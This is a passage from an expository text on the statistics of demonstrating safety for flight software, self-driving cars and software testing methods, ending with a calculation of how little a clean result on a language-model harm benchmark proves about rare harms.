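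Their count also leaves out software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose fully down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor mention these accidents and conclude that the main weakness is in the requirements. The failure rate that matters to a passenger includes errors in both the software and its requirements, so these accidents count toward it.

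In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini had answered a similar defence from people who cited their own argument in support of DO-178B. These people reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify software without asking for it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable system, and that choosing between certification methods means asking which gives better assurance of few accidents, which is a question about probability. Their claim had always concerned what anyone could know about a particular system before it entered service. In 1993 they had allowed that a manufacturer might achieve the required rate, but would find out only after a great deal of operational use.

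They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, although these raise doubts about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program can recognise a wrong answer. Where the evidence still falls short, they saw a choice between deploying the system with limited confidence, not deploying it, and openly accepting a less strict requirement for its first years in service. Designers can also make safety depend less on the software. Under draft guidance from the early 1990s, British nuclear inspectors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection also had to have a separate safety system.

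## Self-driving cars: road miles and partly stated priors

Self-driving cars have a much easier safety target than flight-control software. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 270 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. Even this level of safety is hard to demonstrate by road testing. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

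### Miles without a death

Their first calculation assumes that the cars kill nobody during the test. At the human rate, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the minimum because it assumes no deaths, and real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. The tester then has to estimate the rate from a count of deaths, and a count of x has a standard deviation of about √x. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96/√x as a fraction of the estimate. Reducing it to 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate.

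Showing that the cars are better than people is harder still, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one, they would cause about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, compared with 54 for human drivers, and the tester would have only an even chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

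| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

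Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly, which makes these distances too short. But the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

### A prior stated only in part

None of this uses what a company knows about its car before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that this knowledge can be substantial. Many designs back up the machine-learning software with a simpler safety system that can, for instance, stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods.

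That knowledge is hard to turn into a prior. An assessor may be able to defend one statement, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is below some figure, but not a whole probability distribution. Fitting a Beta distribution to the statement adds beliefs that the assessor never expressed, as happened with the contrast agent, and these can determine the result when failures are few.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend, instead of choosing a whole curve. They then consider every prior that agrees with that part and report the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives. In Zhao and his co-authors' example, the company's engineering goal is a death rate g of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of the human rate h. The assessor has prior confidence c that the car meets this goal, and wants to be 95% confident that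 the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

To find the worst prior, consider how a run of n miles without a death changes the odds. The run has probability of about e^(−np) at a death rate of p, so it favours low rates. The least favourable prior makes the run as improbable as possible if the car is safe and as probable as possible if it is not:

- The share c must lie at or below the goal. The worst place for it is exactly at g, the highest rate allowed there, where a clean run is least probable.
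- The remaining 1 − c can lie anywhere above the goal. Anything between g and h would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior puts nothing there. Rates far above h would make the clean run improbable, so the test would quickly discredit them. The worst place is just above h, where the claim is false but the car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

The worst prior therefore consists of two spikes, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds that the claim is true:

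posterior odds = c/(1 − c) × e^(n(h − g))

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. When c is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the test has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. When c is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report both mileage figures. The other entries in this table follow from their formula, including the last column, which covers the case where there is a death.

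| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.49 billion |

An assessor who gives the goal even odds needs almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock, who used no prior. The saving of 206 million miles at 90% comes entirely from the prior. The shorter road test supplies about one bit of evidence, compared with 4.3 bits over 275 million miles. The argument therefore depends on how good the reasons are for being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be free of safety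 faults after similar verification. This raises the question of similarity that Littlewood and Strigini could not answer for flight software.

The method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles are driven without failure, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is any lower. For claims slightly looser than the goal, it can require more miles than the calculation without a prior.

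### Which claim the worst prior is worst for

The worst-case prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that whether such a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model.

Suppose a regulator cares about the expected death rate, which determines how many deaths to expect from the fleet. The worst prior still puts 90% of the probability at the goal, but it puts the other 10% at a different rate. A rate just above the human one would add few deaths, and the test would have largely ruled out a very high rate. The expected death rate is highest when the 10% is placed at about one death in the distance already driven, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the cars could have driven that far without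 a death.

Zhao and colleagues give the formula for this case. With 90% prior confidence, about 3.6 million miles without a death are enough to guarantee an expected death rate no higher than the human one. With 10% prior confidence, it takes about 100 million miles. These distances are far shorter than the 69 million and 476 million miles needed, respectively, for 95% confidence, because a few million miles are enough to make the most dangerous possibilities improbable. The shorter test is reasonable for a regulator weighing total expected deaths, but not for one who wants assurance that this particular fleet is no worse than human drivers.

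### What one death does

With one death in n miles, the likelihood is proportional to p × e^(−np). Zhao and his co-authors assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can always fail. A death is least likely for a car at this floor, so the worst prior moves its whole 90% there from the goal. The death then favours the rate just above the human one by a factor of about 11 million, and restoring 95% confidence takes 1.56 billion miles in all. With a uniform prior, one death raises the required distance only from 275 million miles to 435 million.

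The published examples show the same pattern for stricter claims. Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a death rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death takes 3.88 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. They also consider a company that calls the death bad luck, leaves the car unchanged and asks to keep testing until it can make its old claim again. The extra distance required levels off at 1/g, or about 9.2 billion miles, as the distance driven without a death beforehand increases.

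These figures depend heavily on the floor. The example's floor of 10⁻¹⁵ is illustrative, and it has little effect until a death occurs. In the table, raising the prior confidence from 10% to 95% shortens the test required after one death by only a quarter. If the assessor could defend putting the 90% at the goal itself instead of anywhere below it, the distance would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 500 million. So a death should prompt the assessor to say more about the rates a well-designed car might have.

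The worst prior also depends on the result, so it changes after the death, and the minimum confidence before and after does not reflect one person's beliefs. The rule that the expected posterior equals the prior applies to each prior separately, but it need not hold for the lowest confidence across all of them. The method's guaranteed minimum can therefore fall much further than any one assessor's belief would.

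### Miles that are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial with the same failure rate. But cars in a fleet share software, and a storm or a badly marked road can cause several failures in a row. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used the example of a nuclear protection system to show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They extended the method to cars in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

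The model has one additional parameter, λ, the probability that a failure on one mile is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals the overall failure rate, the miles are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster. If λ = 1, either every mile has a failure or none does, so a billion clean miles are no better evidence than one, because the first clean mile guarantees that the rest will be clean.

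The assessor states the probability that failures cluster. The worst prior puts all of that probability on the extreme case of clustering, with a failure rate just above the acceptable one, and no amount of driving can rule that case out. In the example with 90% prior confidence, a 1% belief in clustering raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 82 million. With a 5% belief, the assessor can never reach 95% confidence, because a clean record can raise confidence to at most 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or 94.7%.

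Beyond a certain point, more clean driving lowers the confidence. A car that meets the engineering goal should kill somebody about once in 9 billion miles, so a much longer run without a death becomes increasingly unlikely for such a car, but remains almost certain under the extreme case. With the 1% belief in clustering, confidence drops back below 95% after about 14 billion miles. Salako and Zhao point out that unusually easy test conditions or unnoticed failures could produce such a run in practice. A few isolated failures would rule out the extreme case, and confidence could then approach certainty if enough clean miles followed.

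No real fleet behaves like the extreme case, so the 94.7% ceiling is pessimistic for a company that can show its cars have driven in varied conditions. The calculation is most useful to an assessor deciding when to stop adding miles of the same kind and look for evidence that the conditions were representative.

### New software and new cities

Companies update their cars during testing and move them to new places, so most of a car's record comes from an earlier version or another city. Zhao and colleagues ask how much of that record still counts if the assessor is fairly sure the new situation is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence.

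If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no road test. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that would be enough for a car assessed from scratch. The 80% figure is higher because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but for the new version has only the comparison with the old one. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version should therefore include that evidence.

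A longer safe record for the old version can even increase the distance the new one must drive. The worst prior gives some probability to the old car being nearly perfect and the new one being slightly worse than a human driver. The more miles the old car drives safely, the more probable this becomes compared with both versions being merely very good.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, counting traffic scenarios instead of miles. The assessor is 80% confident for each season that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter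 scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario.

They base the 90% on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. This drop justifies expecting fewer failures only if the car fails mainly in those scenarios. They keep the software the same throughout their example and leave updates to future work. Updates are harder to handle because they can add faults that weather data would not reveal.

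### Deploying in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that regulators would have to let some cars onto the road before anyone could prove them safe, and revise the rules as evidence came in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and co-authors that gives this approach a statistical basis. A company starts with a small fleet, and each period without a failure supports a prediction for the next, limited period.

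The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad gives a formula for the lowest probability that the next stage of driving will be free of failures, given that the stage before it was. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is low enough to ignore over the distances in question. After a clean stage of any length, the chance that a second stage of the same length is also clean is at least 97.4%. If the second stage is only a tenth as long, the chance is at least 99.6%. Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior gave one half for a second stage of equal length, so the higher figure again comes mostly from the prior. The prediction is still useful after a modest amount of driving, and proceeding in stages limits how many people are exposed if the prior was wrong. The process has to start again, at least in part, whenever the software changes.

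### How much detail the records keep

Many operating logs record that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard. Recording the distinction takes some work because, once the monitor has made the car brake, an analyst has to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

The missing detail makes no difference when there are no failures. After one failure it can matter greatly, and the assessor with the more detailed log may be less confident. Suppose that assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly. Under the worst prior, a good monitor then has zero probability of intervening needlessly, so a single needless intervention reduces confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. If an assessor knows only that one failure occurred, their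 confidence can recover with later success.

The remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible breakdown of the failures by type and report the lowest. For a single failure, the fall in confidence to zero reflects the same weakness as the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, since it disappears once the assessor can defend a minimum rate for each type. Even then, the assessor can need a thousand times as many miles as one with the cruder log.

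### What the driving record can support

Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Two crashes caused injuries, and none caused a death. Seven were too minor for an official report. The other four compare with the 2.5 reported crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock note that an earlier comparison with human drivers did not support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

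Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. The fleet has kept driving since, so the table uses the 2013 rates for human drivers to show what can be inferred from a record of a given length.

| Miles driven | Reported injuries expected at the human rate | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of no deaths at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
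| 1.3 million | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 20 million | 15 | 0.22 | 80% |
| 100 million | 77 | 1.09 | 34% |
| 275 million | 212 | 3 | 5% |

Twenty million miles are enough to test a claim about injuries. If injuries were independent, eight or fewer over that distance would be significantly below the human rate at the 95% level. Over 100 million miles, the threshold would be 62, so a rate a fifth below the human one would be just low enough to be significant. But injuries aren't fully independent, because one crash can injure several people. A company also has to compare its cars with human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads, and the human figures cover every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Many early test miles also had a trained driver ready to take over, so they are weaker evidence about a car with nobody at the wheel.

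The same 20 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths. If there were no deaths in those miles, that would be about 0.3 bits of evidence against the cars having the human death rate, and 100 million miles without a death would provide 1.6 bits. A good injury record is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it can't replace counting them, because fatal crashes may have different causes from those that only injure. Without a strong prior, claiming parity on deaths requires 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one.

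Companies also report disengagements, which are much more frequent and occur when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found them useful for planning tests, but they warn against treating a falling rate as evidence of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, watch it less closely and miss moments when they should take over. The count would then fall partly because drivers had become worse at catching failures.

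## Searching for faults or sampling real use

Most miles in a road test are uneventful, so a company could learn about dangerous situations sooner by seeking them out. Software testers have argued since the 1980s about whether to seek out failures in this way. Targeted testing uses inputs that seem likely to cause failures, while representative sampling draws inputs with the same frequencies as in real use and waits for failures to turn up. Most of the industry used targeted testing, but a development method called Cleanroom generally dropped it in favour of careful design and representative sampling. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) reports that the idea of dropping targeted tests profoundly disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software, and that one critic said Cleanroom led to false confidence.

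The two camps had partly different aims. A tester may want to find a failure, to make the program more reliable by fixing the faults that tests reveal, or to estimate how often the program will fail in use. A method that suits one of these aims can be poor for another.

### Finding a failure

Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups, for instance by which feature of the program they use, and tries at least one input from each group. In random testing, the tester draws the same number of inputs from real use without regard to the groups. If the program's overall failure rate is p, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If group i has failure rate gᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, partition testing finds at least one with probability

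1 − (1 − g₁)^n₁ × (1 − g₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − g_k)^n_k

Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 groups, with one partition test per group. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Random and partition testing performed about equally well, although these assumptions seem to favour partition testing, which is almost sure to expose any group in which nearly every input fails. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be more efficient if working out the groups took more effort than running seven extra tests.

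Hamlet and Taylor found this result so counterintuitive that, in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), they varied the settings of Duran and Ntafos's model to look for a case where partition testing was clearly better. They found none, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective. They also noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software. At realistic failure rates, the difference between the methods can almost vanish. Suppose there are 25 groups of inputs of equal size, all the failures are in one of them, and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Either method then has about a 0.25% chance of finding a failure with 25 tests.

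Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor put the failures in groups that random inputs seldom reached. In one experiment, they gave a program 24 such groups. Partition testing was clearly superior when each of these groups had a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was significantly better when that chance was 0.1%, because partition testing spent nearly all its tests on groups with few failures to find.

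Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. It mattered much less whether all the inputs in a group behaved alike, which testers had thought essential. They therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code changed late in the design, and code that makes one of its authors uneasy.

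*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* compares random and systematic testing by how many errors each finds in the same time. It assumes an ideal form of systematic testing, which runs exactly one test from each group of inputs, and that one test is enough to show whether the group contains an error. But choosing each test requires analysis, which takes time. If the analysis takes long enough, random testing finds more errors.

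*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Proportional partition testing, which gives each group a number of tests proportional to its share of real use, is never worse than random testing at finding a failure. With n tests, its chance of missing every failure is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' success rates, raised to the power n. That mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean, 1 − p, so the chance is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance under random testing. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) notes that later studies concentrated on the proportional version. Its advantage is small when every group's failure rate is low, since both methods then find a failure with probability close to np.

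### Improving the program

Fixing a fault helps users only to the extent that they would have run into it. Frankl, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues therefore compared testing methods by the failure rate that remains after the tester fixes every fault found. They divided the inputs that make a program fail into regions, each of which one fix repairs. Region i causes failures in use at rate qᵢ, and each targeted test lands in it with probability dᵢ. They assumed that the tester notices every failure and that each fix repairs its whole region without causing new failures.

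A region survives T targeted tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T. The expected failure rate of the repaired program is therefore

targeted testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

representative sampling: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

Targeted testing is better if it is more likely than ordinary use to hit every region, which Frankl and colleagues call a very strong assumption. If the targeted tests mostly hit regions that users rarely reach, the tester keeps finding and fixing failures but the program gets hardly any more reliable. They call this the "debugger's nightmare".

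In one example, a program has one large region that causes failures on 1% of real inputs and five small ones that cause failures on 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The tester can run six tests and wants to bring the failure rate down to 1% or less, which means fixing either the large region or all five small ones. A targeted tester aims one test at each region. In the table, the test aimed at the large region has a 1% chance of hitting it, and the chance of hitting each small region varies.

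| Six tests | Chance of finding any failure | Expected failure rate after fixes | Chance of reaching 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sampling | 9% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| Targeted, 50% chance of hitting each small region | 97% | 1.24% | 4.1% |
| Targeted, 70% chance for each | 99.8% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Targeted, certain to hit four, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 1.09% | 2.0% |
| Targeted, certain to hit all five | 100% | 0.99% | 100% |

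(The published table has 0.10% for the expected failure rate in the last row, but the formula gives 0.99%.)

A targeted tester with a 50% chance of hitting each small region is over ten times as likely to find a failure as one who samples real use. The targeted tester is less likely to reach the target, though, because they have only one chance to hit the large region, while each of the six tests sampled from real use could hit it.

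The better method can also change as testing goes on. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large region and 19 small ones. After 400 tests, targeted testing leaves a failure rate of 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for representative sampling. The two methods are equal at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, representative sampling has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while targeted testing is still at 0.19% because it almost never hits the small regions.

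If a program is very reliable, representative sampling will rarely produce a failure to fix, so only targeted testing has a realistic chance of improving it further. Even when targeted testing does improve the program, it can't show how reliable the program has become.

### Estimating the failure rate

If 3 of 300 targeted tests fail, the tester knows that the program can fail, but not that it fails on 1% of real inputs. The real rate depends on how often users supply inputs like those. For the same reason, a language model's failure rate on hostile prompts differs from its rate in ordinary use.

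Targeted tests that find no failures are also hard to interpret. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a tester needs about 4.6 million representative tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million inputs. Even if partition testing is about as good as random testing, passing one test from each of 100 groups supports high confidence only in a failure rate below about 1 in 25. They consider a final test made up of old debugging tests especially untrustworthy, because programmers have already fixed the faults those tests exposed and there is no reason to expect the same tests to expose the remaining ones.

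But a clean targeted result can be strong evidence against a particular fault. Suppose a suspected fault would make half of all inputs of a certain type fail. If the fault exists, the probability that ten independent tests of that type all pass is 1 in 1,024, so ten passes provide 10 bits of evidence against it. Ten representative tests might not include that type of input. To convert evidence about one type of input into an overall failure rate, the tester needs to know how common that type is.

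### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets the tester choose dangerous inputs more often than users do and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each result gets a weight of P(x)/Q(x), so if the tester tries an input 1,000 times as often as users do, a failure on it counts for a thousandth as much. After n tests with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the estimated failure rate is

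p̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of each term is the sum over all inputs of Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x). Q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of f(x) × P(x), which is the true failure rate p. The estimate is therefore right on average, provided that the test gives some chance to every input that can occur in use and cause a failure.

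It can still be badly wrong in any one run. Its variance is

(1/n) × [Σ f(x) × P(x)²/Q(x) − p²]

The sum becomes very large if some failing inputs are much rarer in the test than in real use. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 real inputs, but the tester, who is looking elsewhere, draws those inputs only once in 100 million tests. Each failing input drawn would have a weight of 10,000. In 300,000 tests, the tester has a 99.7% chance of never hitting the fault and estimating its contribution as zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, the tester hits it once and estimates 3.3%. The average over many runs is correct, but no single run comes close to 1 in 10,000. A representative sample of 300,000 inputs would have included about 30 of these failures.

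A tester who has missed the fault will also be overconfident, because the margin of error is calculated from the same results. The ideal Q would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their frequency in use. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but to construct this Q the tester would have to know every failure already, and testing would be unnecessary.

The variance also grows when an input is a long sequence of events, such as a drive through traffic. A sequence's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Each step's weight averages 1, but if its square averages 1.1 and the steps are independent, the square of the sequence's weight averages about 13,800 after 100 steps. A tester can limit the variance by changing the frequencies at only a few steps, because every step left at its real frequencies has a weight of 1.

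### A hazard in one of every 10,000 inputs

Suppose that a tester has identified a hazardous region that makes up 1 in 10,000 real inputs. The region's contribution to the overall failure rate is its share of use multiplied by the failure rate inside it. The tester draws 300 inputs from the region, in the proportions in which they occur there, and sees no failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate inside the region is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so the region's contribution is at most

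0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Without targeting the region, the tester would need about 3 million clean representative tests for the same bound. About 300 of those would fall in the region, so both tests contain the same amount of evidence about it. The targeted tester saves the other 2,999,700 tests.

Those tests would have bounded the failure rate everywhere else. None of the 300 targeted tests can reveal a fault outside the region that affects 1 in 1,000 real inputs. Adding 300 clean tests from the rest of real use would bound the failure rate there at only about 1%, and lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. Targeting therefore reduces total testing only if the tester has another reason to think the rest of the inputs are safe, such as a long service record or a defensible prior.

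The estimate of the region's share of use may also be wrong. If the share is really 1 in 1,000, the region's contribution could be as high as 1 in 100,000, and running more tests inside the region won't correct the error. Suppose the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from finding 10 inputs from the region in a log of 100,000. With 95% confidence, the true share could be as high as 1.7 in 10,000, which raises the bound on the contribution to 1.7 in a million. Because this bound combines two 95% limits, its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. The log must also come from the conditions in which people will use the program.

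A safer design draws half of the inputs from the region and half from real use as a whole. Inputs in the region then have a weight of about 0.0002, and all others have a weight of 2. Since no weight exceeds 2, the variance is never much more than twice that of the same number of representative tests, even if the tester was wrong about where failures are most likely. If one of 600 tests fails, that failure adds about 1 in 3 million to the estimate if it was in the region and 1 in 300 if it was outside, but a tester who counted failures without weighting them would treat the two as equally serious.

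### Simulated traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a self-driving car would crash. They simulated ordinary traffic using large records of human driving, then made the surrounding cars occasionally do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Every tenth of a second, a neural network could set the probability that the most critical nearby car would make a dangerous move. The other cars kept their natural behaviour, which limited how much the importance weights grew.

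Training the network was difficult because crashes are so rare that almost none of the data is informative. The solution was to train only on moments when a move by the surrounding cars could have affected the risk of a crash. In a related task, where the goal was simply to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes.

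The basic experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway and aimed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Ordinary simulation needs about (1.645/0.3)², or 30, crashes to do this. The car crashed in about 1 in 6 million drives, so ordinary simulation needed 190 million drives. The accelerated version needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

To check the result, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary drives and 3.15 million accelerated ones. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in accelerated traffic, but after weighting, the overall crash rate, the rates for different types of crash and the distribution of impact speeds all agreed within the precision of the test. This is a good check, though the ordinary drives would have included only about 37 crashes, which leaves a margin of error of about 27% on the overall rate and a wider one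 for each type of crash. The speed-up was much smaller than 20,000 because the weights were uneven. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 accelerated drives would have been enough.

An earlier training scheme underestimated the crash rate. It collected data using the network's current choices, so if the network stopped choosing a move that led to crashes, it would get no more data about that move. The final scheme collected data with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous move. A test can therefore miss part of the danger without any sign of this in its results. Feng and colleagues could compare the estimate with ordinary simulation, but a tester usually can't do that for a system too reliable to test in the ordinary way.

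The speed-up was about 940 for simulated 25-kilometre trips and 2,370 at a busy German roundabout. The claimed speed-up of a hundred thousand comes from experiments in which a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove among virtual cars on two Michigan test tracks. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 156 runs on a highway loop and 117 on an urban track. Feng and colleagues estimate that ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million runs, which gives speed-ups of about 160,000 and 180,000. They used simpler traffic models on the tracks because the fuller ones would still have required around 10,000 loops.

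The track results have much weaker support than the thousandfold speed-up in simulation, because nobody could drive 25 million loops to check them. With so few runs, one unseen type of crash with a large weight could change the estimate considerably. Both speed-ups apply to crashes of any severity, including those that only damage property, so they do not directly reduce the hundreds of millions of road miles needed for a claim about deaths.

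Weighting makes the estimate match the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. If drivers cut in twice as often as the simulation assumes, crashes caused by cutting in will be about twice as common as estimated, and running more simulated drives won't correct the error. The experiments mainly varied road layout and the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggested adding weather and other conditions, which would require a lot of data on how often those conditions occur.

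The search for dangerous moves can also be poorly matched to the car, because developers usually design the tests using simplified stand-ins that may crash in different situations. Feng and colleagues reused their simulated traffic for a second driving model without retraining the network, and still got an accurate estimate about a thousand times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) handles larger mismatches by combining several stand-ins and adjusting how much each one counts. It concentrates on the situations where the stand-ins and the car differ most in safety, and tries the method on simulated overtaking. Better stand-ins reduce the number of tests needed, but the weights on the test results still depend on knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads.

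## A language-model benchmark with no harmful outputs

Tests of language models also raise the questions of how test inputs relate to real use and how much a clean record proves. A developer typically runs each new model on a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts, and has a person or another model judge whether each answer is harmful. If the judge finds none harmful, the developer may cite that as a reason to release the model.

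In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur calculates how far such a result should change anyone's beliefs. Kaur, the only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it by hand. Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless, but argues that they can't show much about rare harms.

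### The evidence in a clean result

Let u be the harm rate of an unsafe model and s the lower harm rate of an acceptably safe one. If the prompts are independent, the unsafe model gets through n of them without a harmful answer with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, and the safe model with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

((1 − u)/(1 − s))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used list of requests for harmful content, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and a safe model to 0.05%, the unsafe model has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on the benchmark and the safe model has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.77, or 0.375 bits of evidence that the model is safe. Someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%.

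To find how many prompts a tester needs, set the likelihood ratio to some target τ and take logarithms:

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − u)/(1 − s))

When both rates are small, this is close to ln(1/τ)/(u − s). Kaur keeps the safe rate at half the unsafe one, because developers often claim to have halved a model's harm rate. Anthropic did so in 2023, when Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the new model as twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses. The required number of prompts is then:

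| Effect of a clean result on the odds | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench is enough to divide the odds by ten. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a developer could feasibly run. With that limit, no clean result can halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The preprint does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the rates are largely unmeasured.

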